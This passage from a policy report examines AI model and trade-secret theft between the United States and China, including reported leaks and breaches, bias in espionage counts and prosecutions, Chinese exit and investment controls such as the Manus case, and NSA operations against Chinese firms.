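American laboratories also accuse one another of theft. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it was hiring xAI's staff to obtain xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. Although the alleged beneficiary was another American company, the suits matter here because a secret that spreads to several American laboratories can leak to China from any of them.

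Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the model's weights online for anyone to download. This is the best-known leak of an American company's weights, and it did not require a break-in. LLaMA was weaker than the best models of the time, and Meta later released its successors openly.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of intercepting conversations or trying to. On 30 September the company had found a recording device, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port, behind a conference-room television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that footage showed the engineer near the room about six times, although he had no authority to enter it. OpenAI then installed a camera, which filmed him checking behind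 the television. The criminal complaint does not give a motive, and the ABC report mentions no connection with China. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. A recorder in a meeting room could still have captured algorithmic secrets.

Later that month the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The intrusion reached salary records and internal messages (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Anthropic confirmed a limited breach that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said that weights, source code and conversations with Claude were unaffected, and that Cathedral had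 overstated the risk and broken the rules for outside security testers. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

Cathedral's success suggests that a well-funded intelligence service could get at least as far as a start-up did. It does not show that an intruder could have taken Claude's weights, which have different defences from personnel files. Cathedral also had good reason to publicise what it did, whereas a spy would have kept quiet.

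Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University gave the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, a broader account of how China obtains American AI. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) describes recruitment of researchers, smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, and distillation. It discusses theft of weights as something China may want to do, but reports no case of it. Lohn thinks China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently. He thinks Anthropic's Mythos changed that because it is very good at finding security flaws and is not generally available, so China would have to steal it even to learn what it can do. If he is right, the absence of known cases so far is weak evidence that theft will be rare in the next few years.

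### Why the known cases do not add up to a count

Suppose that N thefts occur in one direction and that each has a probability q of becoming public. The expected number of known cases is then

$$R = qN$$

If China and the United States each stole from the other 100 times, and 20 per cent of the Chinese thefts and 2 per cent of the American ones became public, newspapers would report 20 Chinese thefts and 2 American ones. The recorded ratio would be ten to one, although the true ratio was one to one.

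Anyone who wants to recover the true ratio from the recorded one has to correct for publication. With C for thefts by China and U for thefts by the United States,

$$\frac{N_C}{N_U} = \frac{R_C}{R_U} \times \frac{q_U}{q_C}$$

In the example, multiplying the recorded ratio of ten to one by one tenth shows that the two countries stole equally often. If 10 per cent of American thefts became public instead of 2 per cent, the same recorded ratio would mean that China stole five times as often as the United States. Nobody has measured how likely each country's AI thefts are to become public, so even an accurate tally of known cases is compatible with very different amounts of theft.

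No theft of AI model weights has been publicly confirmed. If each theft had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the probability that five thefts would all stay secret would be 0.8⁵, or about one third. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore some evidence against dozens of thefts, but hardly any against one or two.

q probably differs between the two countries. Governments publicise thefts they suffer and keep quiet about those they commit, so what the public knows about theft from American companies comes mostly from American institutions. US prosecutors publish indictments, sometimes against people they have little hope of arresting, such as the five Chinese military hackers they charged in 2014. Chinese authorities sometimes accuse the United States of hacking, but they try espionage cases largely in secret and control what the press can report about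 them.

American companies also choose what to reveal. In early 2023 a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and took details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its staff that April, but it didn't tell the public or the FBI because it thought the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. By contrast, Anthropic, which wants tighter chip controls, has publicised Chinese distillation in detail.

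Many thefts go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, describes a case discovered by chance. Two engineers working for the American companies Avago and Skyworks took designs for filters used in wireless devices and moved to Tianjin University. The companies learned of the theft only when one engineer's former boss visited him in Tianjin and recognised Avago's technology in his laboratory.

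Discovery can also take decades. Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Rockwell and later Boeing, offered help to a Chinese institute in 1979. The FBI searched his house in 2006 and found more than 250,000 pages from defence contractors. Frontier AI companies have existed for much less time, so a thief who joined one early could easily still be working undetected.

Even a change in the number of known cases is hard to interpret. The security company FireEye counted 60 network compromises by Chinese state-backed groups in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by mid-2016. Between those dates, in 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed not to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that the hackers might have become stealthier. In the formula, a fall in N and a fall in q reduce R in the same way.

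### Bias in prosecutions

American prosecutors may also look harder for Chinese spies than for others, and sometimes accuse the wrong people. The legal scholar Andrew Kim tested this in *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), using a random sample of 136 cases under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law used against Ding. The cases involved 187 defendants charged between 1997 and 2015, and Kim estimated their heritage from their names.

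People of Chinese heritage made up 17 per cent of the defendants before 2009 and 52 per cent from 2009 on. About 21 per cent of them were never proven guilty of espionage or another serious crime, compared with 11 per cent of defendants with Western names. Those convicted received an average sentence of 25 months, compared with 11 months for defendants with Western names.

Kim considers this evidence of discrimination. The higher rate of failed cases supports his view, because it suggests that prosecutors charged people of Chinese heritage on weaker evidence. The rise after 2009 is more ambiguous, since both Chinese theft and the FBI's interest in it may have increased. The longer sentences could reflect the theft of more valuable secrets.

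Kim's later study for the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, found that the Justice Department issued press releases for 80 per cent of defendants with Asian names but only 51 per cent of those with Western names. A count based on press releases would therefore overstate the ratio of Asian-named to Western-named defendants by a factor of nearly 1.6, even if every charge were sound.

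The China Initiative was a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. For *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (MIT Technology Review, 2021), Guo, Aloe and Hao built a database of 77 cases and more than 150 defendants from the department's announcements and court records. They reported that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and that only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others concerned academics who had allegedly hidden Chinese affiliations from their universities or funders. After the reporters asked for comment, the department removed more than a dozen cases from its public list.

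Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. That figure exaggerates the programme's failures, because some cases were still pending and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. The breakdown of charges is more informative, because it shows that most China Initiative cases were about something other than economic espionage.

Anming Hu, a professor in Tennessee, is an example. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the FBI first interviewed him about possible links to the Thousand Talents Program, through which China recruits scientists abroad. Prosecutors later charged him over research funding from NASA, which cannot work with Chinese organisations without the FBI's approval. They did not charge him with stealing technology, and a judge acquitted him in 2021.

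The Ding case is a reason for similar caution. In January 2026, the Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges and said the theft was committed on behalf of China's government. A researcher listing state-backed AI thefts would have had one entry from the courts that month and none by the end of August.

### The case that the skew is real

Biased prosecutors could inflate the number of Chinese thefts even if the problem is real. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, lists 224 publicly reported instances up to 2023 in its *Survey of Chinese Espionage in the United States Since 2000*. Members of the Chinese military or government were responsible for 49 per cent of them. About 46 per cent involved hacking, and 54 per cent were attempts to acquire commercial technology. CSIS left out more than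 1,200 lawsuits by American companies over intellectual property. Even if a quarter of its entries were mistaken, a higher share than Kim's figures suggest, 168 would remain.

ITIF's case histories are harder to attribute to prejudice, because several include written instructions, payments or a serving intelligence officer. Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, used an aeronautics university as cover to invite a GE Aviation engineer to give a technical talk. Xu later asked him to copy a directory of the company's files. Belgian authorities arrested Xu in 2018 when he arrived to meet the engineer, and Xu became the first officer of his ministry to stand trial in an American court.

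In another case, a provincial branch of the ministry gave malicious software to an employee at a French aerospace company's Suzhou office, and the employee installed it from a USB drive. The office's head of IT security then kept the ministry informed about the company's investigation.

Commercial motives and state planning also overlapped. DuPont wanted $75 million to license its process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, and the Chinese government declined to pay. Chinese officials later gave the businessman Walter Liew a list of priorities that included this process. He obtained DuPont's trade secrets from its former employees and used them to fulfil contracts worth $24 million with subsidiaries of a state-owned company.

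Google was also a victim of theft long before its code was as valuable as it is now. In 2010 it announced that China had stolen some of its source code in a campaign called Operation Aurora, which hit several dozen other companies too. The campaign began when a Google employee clicked on a link in a message.

These cases make it very likely that Chinese organisations, often with state support, steal a great deal from American companies and would steal from AI laboratories if they could. ITIF also assumes that any technology that reaches a Chinese entity will help China's military, which its cases do not establish. Neither ITIF nor CSIS counts thefts by the United States from China, so their cases are strong evidence that N_C is large in industry as a whole, but no evidence about N_U. Establishing a skew would require a comparable list for the other direction.

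### What would be less biased

Mandatory reporting would give companies less discretion. Lohn describes the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as generic, and suggests that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, might be able to order AI companies to report breaches. Mandatory reporting would improve knowledge of thefts from the United States. But unless China adopted a similar rule, it would also widen the gap between q_C and q_U and make the raw counts of known cases even more lopsided.

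A fairer comparison would need the same method for both countries. A security company from a third country, with clients in both the United States and China, could report how often it found intruders in each, using the same tools and definitions. Its clients would not be a random sample, but neither government would have selected the cases. Documents leaked from intelligence agencies and hacking contractors are also useful because they describe operations from the attacker's side, including some that the victims never noticed. Official archives can provide the same kind of evidence, but they usually open decades too late to guide policy.

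Researchers could also estimate the number of hidden cases from the overlap between two independent lists, as ecologists do when they estimate an animal population by catching and marking some of it twice. If one investigator found 20 thefts, another found 30, and 6 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be

$$\frac{20 \times 30}{6} = 100$$

Two lists of thefts are rarely independent, because thefts that are easy to detect tend to appear on both. This makes the estimate of total thefts too low. A theft that left no trace would not appear on either list.

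Finally, a developer can look for its property in a rival's products, where Avago's manager found his company's by accident in Tianjin. It can plant distinctive false data in its files and check whether the rival's model reproduces the data. This can expose a theft that nobody noticed at the time, though the developer would have to rule out distillation and public text as the source. American companies can do this more easily than Chinese ones because so many Chinese models are open-weight.

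## How the Chinese state controls researchers, data and laboratories

The United States could copy a Chinese lead only if something leaked from Chinese laboratories. Most leading Chinese developers are private companies, like their American competitors, but the Chinese state has a say in where their senior staff travel, what data leaves the country and who may buy them. Each of these controls hinders some kinds of leakage but does little to prevent others.

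| Control | Date | Who or what it covers | Leakage it hinders | Leakage it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel approval | reported May 2026; for some families, September 2026 | leading AI staff, founders and executives | people | hacking; copying by staff who stay |
| Exit and entry rules (Order 841) | in force 15 September 2026 | citizens who break export or technology-trade rules | people | hacking; people already abroad |
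| State-secrets and counter-espionage laws | revised 2024 and 2023 | classified material; other files that bear on national security | documents, insiders | intruders working from abroad |
| Data Security Law | in force 2021 | mainly data that officials class as important | open transfers of data | hacking; companies that ignore the law |
| Technology export licensing | some AI items added 2020 | listed technologies | documents, know-how | covert copying; unlisted methods |
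| Foreign investment security review | in force 2021; Manus order April 2026 | foreign investment in sensitive sectors | ownership | hiring; knowledge already shared |

Travel approval is the only control in the table without a published rule. Most of the evidence for it comes from journalists' anonymous sources.

### Travel approval for AI staff and their families

Government agencies have begun to require some people who do advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before they travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The requirement applies to those the agencies consider strategically important. Reuters repeated the story the same day in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. Earlier limits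 mostly affected managers of state-owned companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics, according to 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a report for the Taiwanese site Newtalk.

The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* calls the curbs informal and reports that employers have been collecting top engineers' passports. Existing law could still support the curbs. The Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, lets central government departments stop a citizen from leaving if they think the person may endanger national security. People who handle state secrets already need permission to go abroad.

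The second of these routes seems to be in use at one chip company. One of its executives told the newspaper Sing Tao (星島日報, *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批*, 2026) that the company's staff who handle secrets, including him, had been under exit restrictions for several years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. His account is also anonymous, but it is first-hand and separate from Bloomberg's sources. It strengthens the case that the practice is real and suggests that parts of the industry had such restrictions long before May 2026.

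On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed approval, even for short trips. Two of its sources said agencies had told several specialists about the family rule, and officials planned to add more people over time, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The rule is not a blanket ban, and 黃 notes that it is unclear whether it covers every restricted employee's family. It did not cover the family of the chip executive, who told Sing Tao that his children could still apply to study abroad.

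These curbs make it harder for foreign companies to hire a Chinese laboratory's best people and for foreign intelligence officers to meet them outside China. Control over families presumably gives researchers who do travel a strong reason to come back. But the curbs cannot stop an engineer in Hangzhou from copying files or sending a message. They also seem to cover only senior people, while the engineers who know in detail how a training run works are often quite junior.

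### The exit rules of September 2026

Premier Li Qiang signed the State Council's new exit and entry regulation, Order 841, which the government published on 31 July. Most of its 19 articles cover matters such as travel warnings, false visa applications and emigration agents. Article 4, the part that matters for AI, lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if they have broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026).

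Under the same article, bans for document fraud or for crimes committed abroad last between six months and three years. DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation* points out that bans for technology violations have no fixed limit. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

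Lawyers disagree about how far Article 4 extends. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, argue that a ban requires an actual violation and that nobody may be stopped merely because of their occupation or employer. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), by CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, finds a clear legal basis for a ban wherever someone might threaten national security, even if they have not broken a specific export rule. The wording favours Song and Guan, since the article begins by referring to a violation. In practice the difference may be small, because the violation can be of "other regulations", the danger need only be possible, and someone who never learns the reasons for a ban can hardly contest them.

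If Song and Guan are right, Article 4 does not authorise the travel approvals that Bloomberg described, which depend on a person's job, but works as a deterrent. Song and Guan advise technology companies to check whether a conversation, a cloud folder, remote access or a portable device could count as exporting controlled technology, and to review employees who plan to join a foreign competitor. An engineer who has explained a controlled method to a foreign colleague now has to worry about the next trip abroad, unless they have already emigrated for good.

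Little is known about enforcement. When the rules took effect, Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said outsiders would learn how Beijing meant to use its "wide remit" only from actual cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). China does not publish its exit bans, and many people discover theirs at the airport. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders counted about 136,000 court verdicts imposing bans in 2025, a tenfold rise in five years. The state therefore uses exit bans routinely, but the count covers every kind of legal case and can't be used to estimate how many AI researchers have been stopped.

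### Laws on secrets, espionage and data

China's state-secrets law, revised in 2024, protects information that officials have classified. People with access to this information need approval to travel, and for a period after leaving their posts they cannot freely travel or change jobs. A private company's unpublished training method would usually be an ordinary trade secret, so this law protects it only if officials classify it because of military or other government work.

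The Counter-Espionage Law is broader. Since its 2023 revision, espionage has included obtaining or supplying "documents, data, materials or items" that bear on national security and interests, even if they are not classified. An AI laboratory's code could easily qualify. The law also lets the state-security authorities bar citizens from leaving China if they might harm national security once abroad. This power does not require a past offence, so it fits the reported travel curbs better than Article 4 does. The law's penalties can deter employees in China from working for a foreign agency, but they do little to deter hackers abroad.

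The Data Security Law, in force since 2021, and the rules made under it require a security assessment before a company sends "important" data abroad. The law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission. These provisions hinder transfers made openly, such as those to a foreign parent company or in response to an American subpoena. They depend on companies complying, which DeepSeek and Moonshot seem not to have done when they passed their customers' requests to Claude. In late September, InternetUA relayed a report that China's internet regulator was checking whether the two companies had passed on the requests.

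### Export licences and the Manus case

Chinese companies need a government licence to export some listed technologies and may not export others at all. In 2020 Beijing added some AI technologies to the list, including speech recognition and personalised content recommendation. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), the licensing system can cover source code, algorithms, training methods and know-how, depending on the technology. Licensing restrains companies that want to operate legally but does not stop theft, and a new method may matter long before officials consider listing it.

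New Chinese rules on investment abroad, in force since 1 July 2026, extend state control to the movement of whole teams. They restrict "dispatching technical personnel across borders", as quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. China previously regulated investment abroad mainly through measures from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the new rules as the first systematic provisions issued as a State Council regulation, which ranks above the commission's measures.

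A month before the State Council issued those rules, the Chinese government undid Meta's purchase of Butterfly Effect, whose team had already left China. The company develops Manus, an AI agent, which is a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding on its own. Butterfly Effect began in Beijing and Wuhan in 2022. In the summer of 2025 it moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion.

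In March 2026, before Order 841 existed, the authorities barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China, according to press reports that CISTEC cites. On 27 April the NDRC prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw. The NDRC's one-sentence order gave no reasons and, as ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* notes, did not name Meta.

O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) explains why the NDRC used the foreign investment security review, created in 2021, to cancel the deal. Officials had also considered the rules on technology exports and data transfers, but those gave them no power to reverse a change of ownership. A merger review would have been slow and would have required officials to publish their reasons. The security review let the NDRC act quickly on national security grounds. The NDRC had never before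 used it to unwind a completed acquisition.

The NDRC did not explain its decision, so its motives can only be inferred. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, suggests that officials worried about losing agent technology developed largely in China, about data and skilled staff moving abroad, and about a precedent for escaping Chinese regulation through Singapore. China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), also mentioned critical technology, data security and the company's restructuring. Manus's founders wanted to sell, so Beijing was willing to stop technology from leaving even with its developers' consent.

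Meta's acquisition of Manus took months to reverse. Meta cut Manus's staff off from its internal data systems in early June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus announced in August that it would delete some users' data from the period since its acquisition on 29 December. By early September, Manus was independent again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

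The order returned Manus, but Meta's engineers kept what they had learned from working alongside its staff for about five months. Meta had also already integrated Manus's operations. The review applies to investments, so an American company could hire five engineers one at a time without filing anything. Beijing's main defence against such hiring is exit controls, which work only on people who are still in China.

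### Official reasons and likely costs

The official purpose of Order 841 is to protect travellers' rights and safeguard "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* accused foreign media of inventing an alarm and said the rules only refine existing ones. This is partly true, since Chinese law already allowed exit bans on national security grounds. The United States also has ownership controls. It screens foreign purchases of its technology companies and has restricted some American investment in Chinese AI since January 2025, but it does not have a comparable system of travel permits for engineers at private AI companies.

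Critics expect China to lose talent because of the controls. In *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026), Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks limits on skilled workers will do more damage than limits on capital, because a company cannot easily replace an engineer "who cannot board a plane". The law professor Henry Gao warns in the same article that the rules could weaken confidence and speed up the outflow of money they are meant to stop. The curbs could also backfire, according to heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*, because ambitious engineers may leave early in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission, and Chinese researchers abroad have a new reason not to come home.

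Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) expected the order to make the Chinese AI sector more cautious, and O’Melveny expects longer reviews and more deals cancelled after completion. Founders who cannot count on selling to a foreign company will find it harder to raise money from foreign investors.

These harms are all predictions, and nobody has yet published figures that would confirm them. Even if the critics are right and China loses some of its future researchers, the controls could still reduce leakage. An engineer who emigrates at 24, before joining a Chinese laboratory, takes a good education abroad but none of the laboratory's secrets.

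### Controlled laboratories can still be insecure

Chinese AI companies can still leak data through unsecured servers, which controls on travel and ownership do not protect. In January 2025, as DeepSeek's R1 model was making the company famous, the American security company Wiz took only minutes to find a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. An intelligence service could have done the same. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats, secret keys and details of internal systems, and anyone who found it could take full control of it. Wiz warned that an attacker might also have been able to read other files on the server, but did not test this. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it.

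In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training, and later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The case involved sabotage rather than theft, but an intern with enough access to disrupt training may well have enough to copy something.

The two incidents show that state control does not guarantee good computer security. Even when the government holds an engineer's passport, the engineer's employer can leave a database open. The incidents do not show that Chinese laboratories are less secure than American ones. A hacker stole design details from OpenAI in 2023, and DeepSeek was a small company when Wiz examined it and has had nearly two years to improve.

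A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a foreign agency trying to steal a model has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding through an insider and, independently, a 40 per cent chance of succeeding by hacking. The chance that at least one attempt works is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)(1 - 0.4) = 0.58$$

If travel controls and fear of prosecution cut the insider's chance of success to 10 per cent, the total chance falls only to 46 per cent. Even if they made recruiting an insider impossible, the total would still be 40 per cent. But many algorithmic secrets exist mainly in people's heads, so an insider is often the better way to steal them, and controls on people could make that theft much slower.

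Many Chinese companies also publish much of what a thief might want. DeepSeek has released the weights of its main models, along with papers on how it trained them. In one week of February 2025 it also published code for moving data between chips, for matrix arithmetic and for file storage. Its employees still know things it has not published, such as which experiments failed and what the next model can do. The travel curbs help protect that knowledge, but the next model's weights are stored on a server, and their safety depends on DeepSeek's own security.

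## What US intelligence can take from Chinese AI developers

Controls on travel do little to stop the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks into foreign computer networks. The NSA has taken source code from a large Chinese technology company before, and Chinese investigators accuse it of many later intrusions. Yet nobody appears to have publicly accused it of taking a model or a training method from a Chinese AI developer. Such thefts may have stayed secret. But the United States had little reason to copy Chinese AI while its own models were ahead, and it has no routine way to pass stolen technology to the private laboratories that could use it. These two reasons explain the absence of reported thefts better than a lack of ability.

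### Spying to know and spying to copy

An intelligence agency can spy on a rival's technology to find out what it does, or to reproduce it. Analysts might need only a Chinese developer's test results, some staff messages and a list of its chips to judge how good an unreleased model is. Engineers trying to reproduce the model need its weights, or the methods and data that produced them.

In the formula E = min(D, L), the theft lag, L, applies only when the country that is behind copies its rival's technology. A US agency could read every email in a Chinese laboratory, and the United States would still have to catch up through its own work. Spying to learn what a rival is doing can shorten that work a little, because engineers who know which method succeeded can avoid testing some that fail.

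For most technologies, assessing a system and using it require different material. A spy who learns the thrust of a jet engine cannot build one. Model weights are an exception, because an agency that steals them to test the model can also use it. A rule that permits theft for assessment but forbids it for commercial gain would therefore do little to stop the agency from getting a usable copy of a model, though it might still keep a stolen training method from American companies.

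### The Huawei operation

The best evidence of American capability is Shotgiant, an operation against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. The New York Times and Der Spiegel disclosed it in March 2014, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) reported that, according to a 2010 document, one of the operation's goals was to find links between Huawei and the People's Liberation Army.

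The NSA also wanted to use Huawei's products to spy on Huawei's customers. *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perlroth, 2014) quotes an NSA document explaining that many of the agency's targets communicated over Huawei equipment, so the agency wanted to know how to exploit it. IEEE Spectrum names Iran, Afghanistan, Pakistan, Kenya and Cuba among the countries of interest.

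Inquirer's *US NSA spies on China telcoms giant Huawei* reports that the NSA gained access to Huawei's email archive, internal documents, messages between senior managers and the secret source code of individual products. According to an internal NSA document, the agency had "so much data that we don't know what to do with it". Der Spiegel's *Targeting Huawei* (2014) lists other Chinese targets, including former president Hu Jintao, the trade ministry, banks and telecommunications companies.

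This account comes from the NSA's own records, so it is strong evidence that the agency could break into a major Chinese company and take its code. But it is about sixteen years old, and a developer that knew foreign spies wanted its unreleased model could guard the weights much more closely than Huawei guarded its email.

The documents mostly describe spying to know. John Bumgarner of the US Cyber Consequences Unit, a research institute, told IEEE Spectrum that the NSA's main aim was probably to confirm its suspicions about Huawei and the army. He thought it would have searched the source code for back doors, or hidden ways into a device. The blog emptywheel (2014) points out that three years into the operation, the NSA still had no proof that the army controlled Huawei but took the code anyway. It infers that Washington also wanted to stop Huawei from winning business from its American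 competitor Cisco. Even if that is right, hindering a competitor's sales is different from copying its products, and the published accounts do not show the NSA giving Huawei's code to Cisco or anyone else.

### Chinese accusations against the NSA

In September 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the NSA of "tens of thousands" of attacks on Chinese networks (Hong Kong Free Press, 2022). It gave the most detail about the alleged attacks on Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and defence research. Lina Lau, a security researcher based in Australia, collected the Chinese evidence in a post on the blog inversecos, *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China’s lense* (2025).

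According to the Chinese investigators, 98 per cent of the attacks took place between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. on the US east coast, and none took place at weekends or on Memorial Day or Independence Day. The attackers used American keyboards. One ran a script without changing its settings, and the error message exposed a directory name that the investigators associated with the NSA's hacking unit. The investigators also found 41 tools. Sixteen matched NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked, 23 were about 97 per cent similar to leaked tools, and the investigators said the NSA had used the other two elsewhere.

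The leak weakens the evidence from matching tools, because anyone could use or alter the NSA's software once it was public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Northwestern Polytechnical University* records that some researchers doubted the accusation for this reason. Working hours and keyboard settings are separate evidence, but SecurityWeek's *How China Pinned University Cyberattacks on NSA Hackers* notes that sophisticated attackers sometimes plant false clues. Lau found no independent verification. The target and the range of evidence make American responsibility plausible, but outsiders cannot check most of that evidence.

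Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne is harsher about Chinese accusations in general. His February 2024 article for KBI Media, *China’s Cyber Revenge*, argues that Chinese companies and agencies supported their accusations with recycled leaks of American documents until 2023, then stopped offering any technical evidence. Cary traces the campaign to July 2021, when the United States, Britain and the European Union jointly condemned Chinese hacking. The state-run Global Times mentioned the NSA twice in 2021, but connected it with hacking 24 times in 2022. Cary also suspects that China's secrecy laws stop its security companies from publishing their data. If so, the intrusions may have happened even though no proof was published.

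China published more detail in October 2025, when the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center, which sets China's standard time. The ministry's own post offered no evidence, according to the Associated Press' *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025). But a technical report by CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, gives a sequence of events:

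- From March 2022 the attackers exploited a flaw in a foreign brand of phone to spy on more than ten employees.
- That September they took the login details for an office computer from a network administrator's phone.
- Between April and August 2023 they logged in to the computer more than 80 times and used it to explore the centre's network.
- From August 2023 they installed specialised software, which they upgraded in 2024 and used to attack an authentication server and a firewall.

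CNCERT counted 42 tools, modules and malicious files. It blamed the NSA mainly because one tool closely resembled DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform, and another restarted with the computer by the same method as known NSA software. The report includes dates, descriptions of the software and the addresses of some servers, which resolves part of Cary's criticism. However, the Shadow Brokers had leaked DanderSpritz too. The Record found no support for the accusation from China's allies or private security companies, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny it.

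A defence university and a national time service are ordinary targets for military intelligence. China came closest to accusing the United States of spying to copy technology in December 2024, when CNCERT said that a suspected American intelligence agency had attacked two Chinese technology organisations to steal trade secrets. According to CyberScoop, one of them designed and researched advanced materials. CGTN's *China releases report on U.S. cyberattacks targeting a tech enterprise* (2025) dates an intrusion through document-management software to 19 August 2024. Chen, Lee and colleagues note in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents* that China did not name the agency in the December case. Advanced materials have both military and commercial uses, so the choice of target does not show whether the attackers wanted to copy anything for American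 industry.

### Collection against Chinese AI developers

There is much less evidence of American spying on Chinese AI. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, could have alleged it when he published a list of AI risks in September 2026, but he did not mention theft. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not claim that anyone had used them against China. His silence about theft is weak evidence that none occurred, since the ministry might not know of a theft or might prefer not to disclose it.

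American intelligence agencies seem to have given Chinese AI companies little attention until recently. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, says that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek's models in early 2025. Chinese newspapers had been profiling the company since 2023, and some Pentagon employees had used its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. According to the article, the agencies still devote most of their resources to traditional threats, though they may have done more secret work on DeepSeek than outsiders know.

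The government has since made foreign AI a higher priority. In July 2025 its AI Action Plan recommended that agencies monitor foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. A researcher at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, called this recommendation critical after the surprise over DeepSeek. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, orders the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise "collection and analysis" of foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness, at every level from chips to applications.

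The order concerns spying to understand foreign AI. It provides for sharing the resulting analysis with allies, but does not tell the agencies to reproduce foreign models or give them to American companies. But a classified annex was due within 90 days, so the public text may not contain all the instructions.

Published intelligence does not show how far US agencies have penetrated Chinese companies. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the joint advisory of September 2026 lists the American models that each of six Chinese developers targeted. American companies could have supplied that information from their own records. The advisory also wrongly lists GPT-5 as a source for DeepSeek's R1, which came out before GPT-5. This error suggests that its writers had not seen R1's training records, though a public advisory may omit or obscure an agency's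 best sources.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models, with one annex about Zhipu and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force and another that is classified. Congress therefore has information about Chinese models that the public does not. That information could have come from intercepted messages, informants or companies, and does not necessarily include anything copied from a laboratory.

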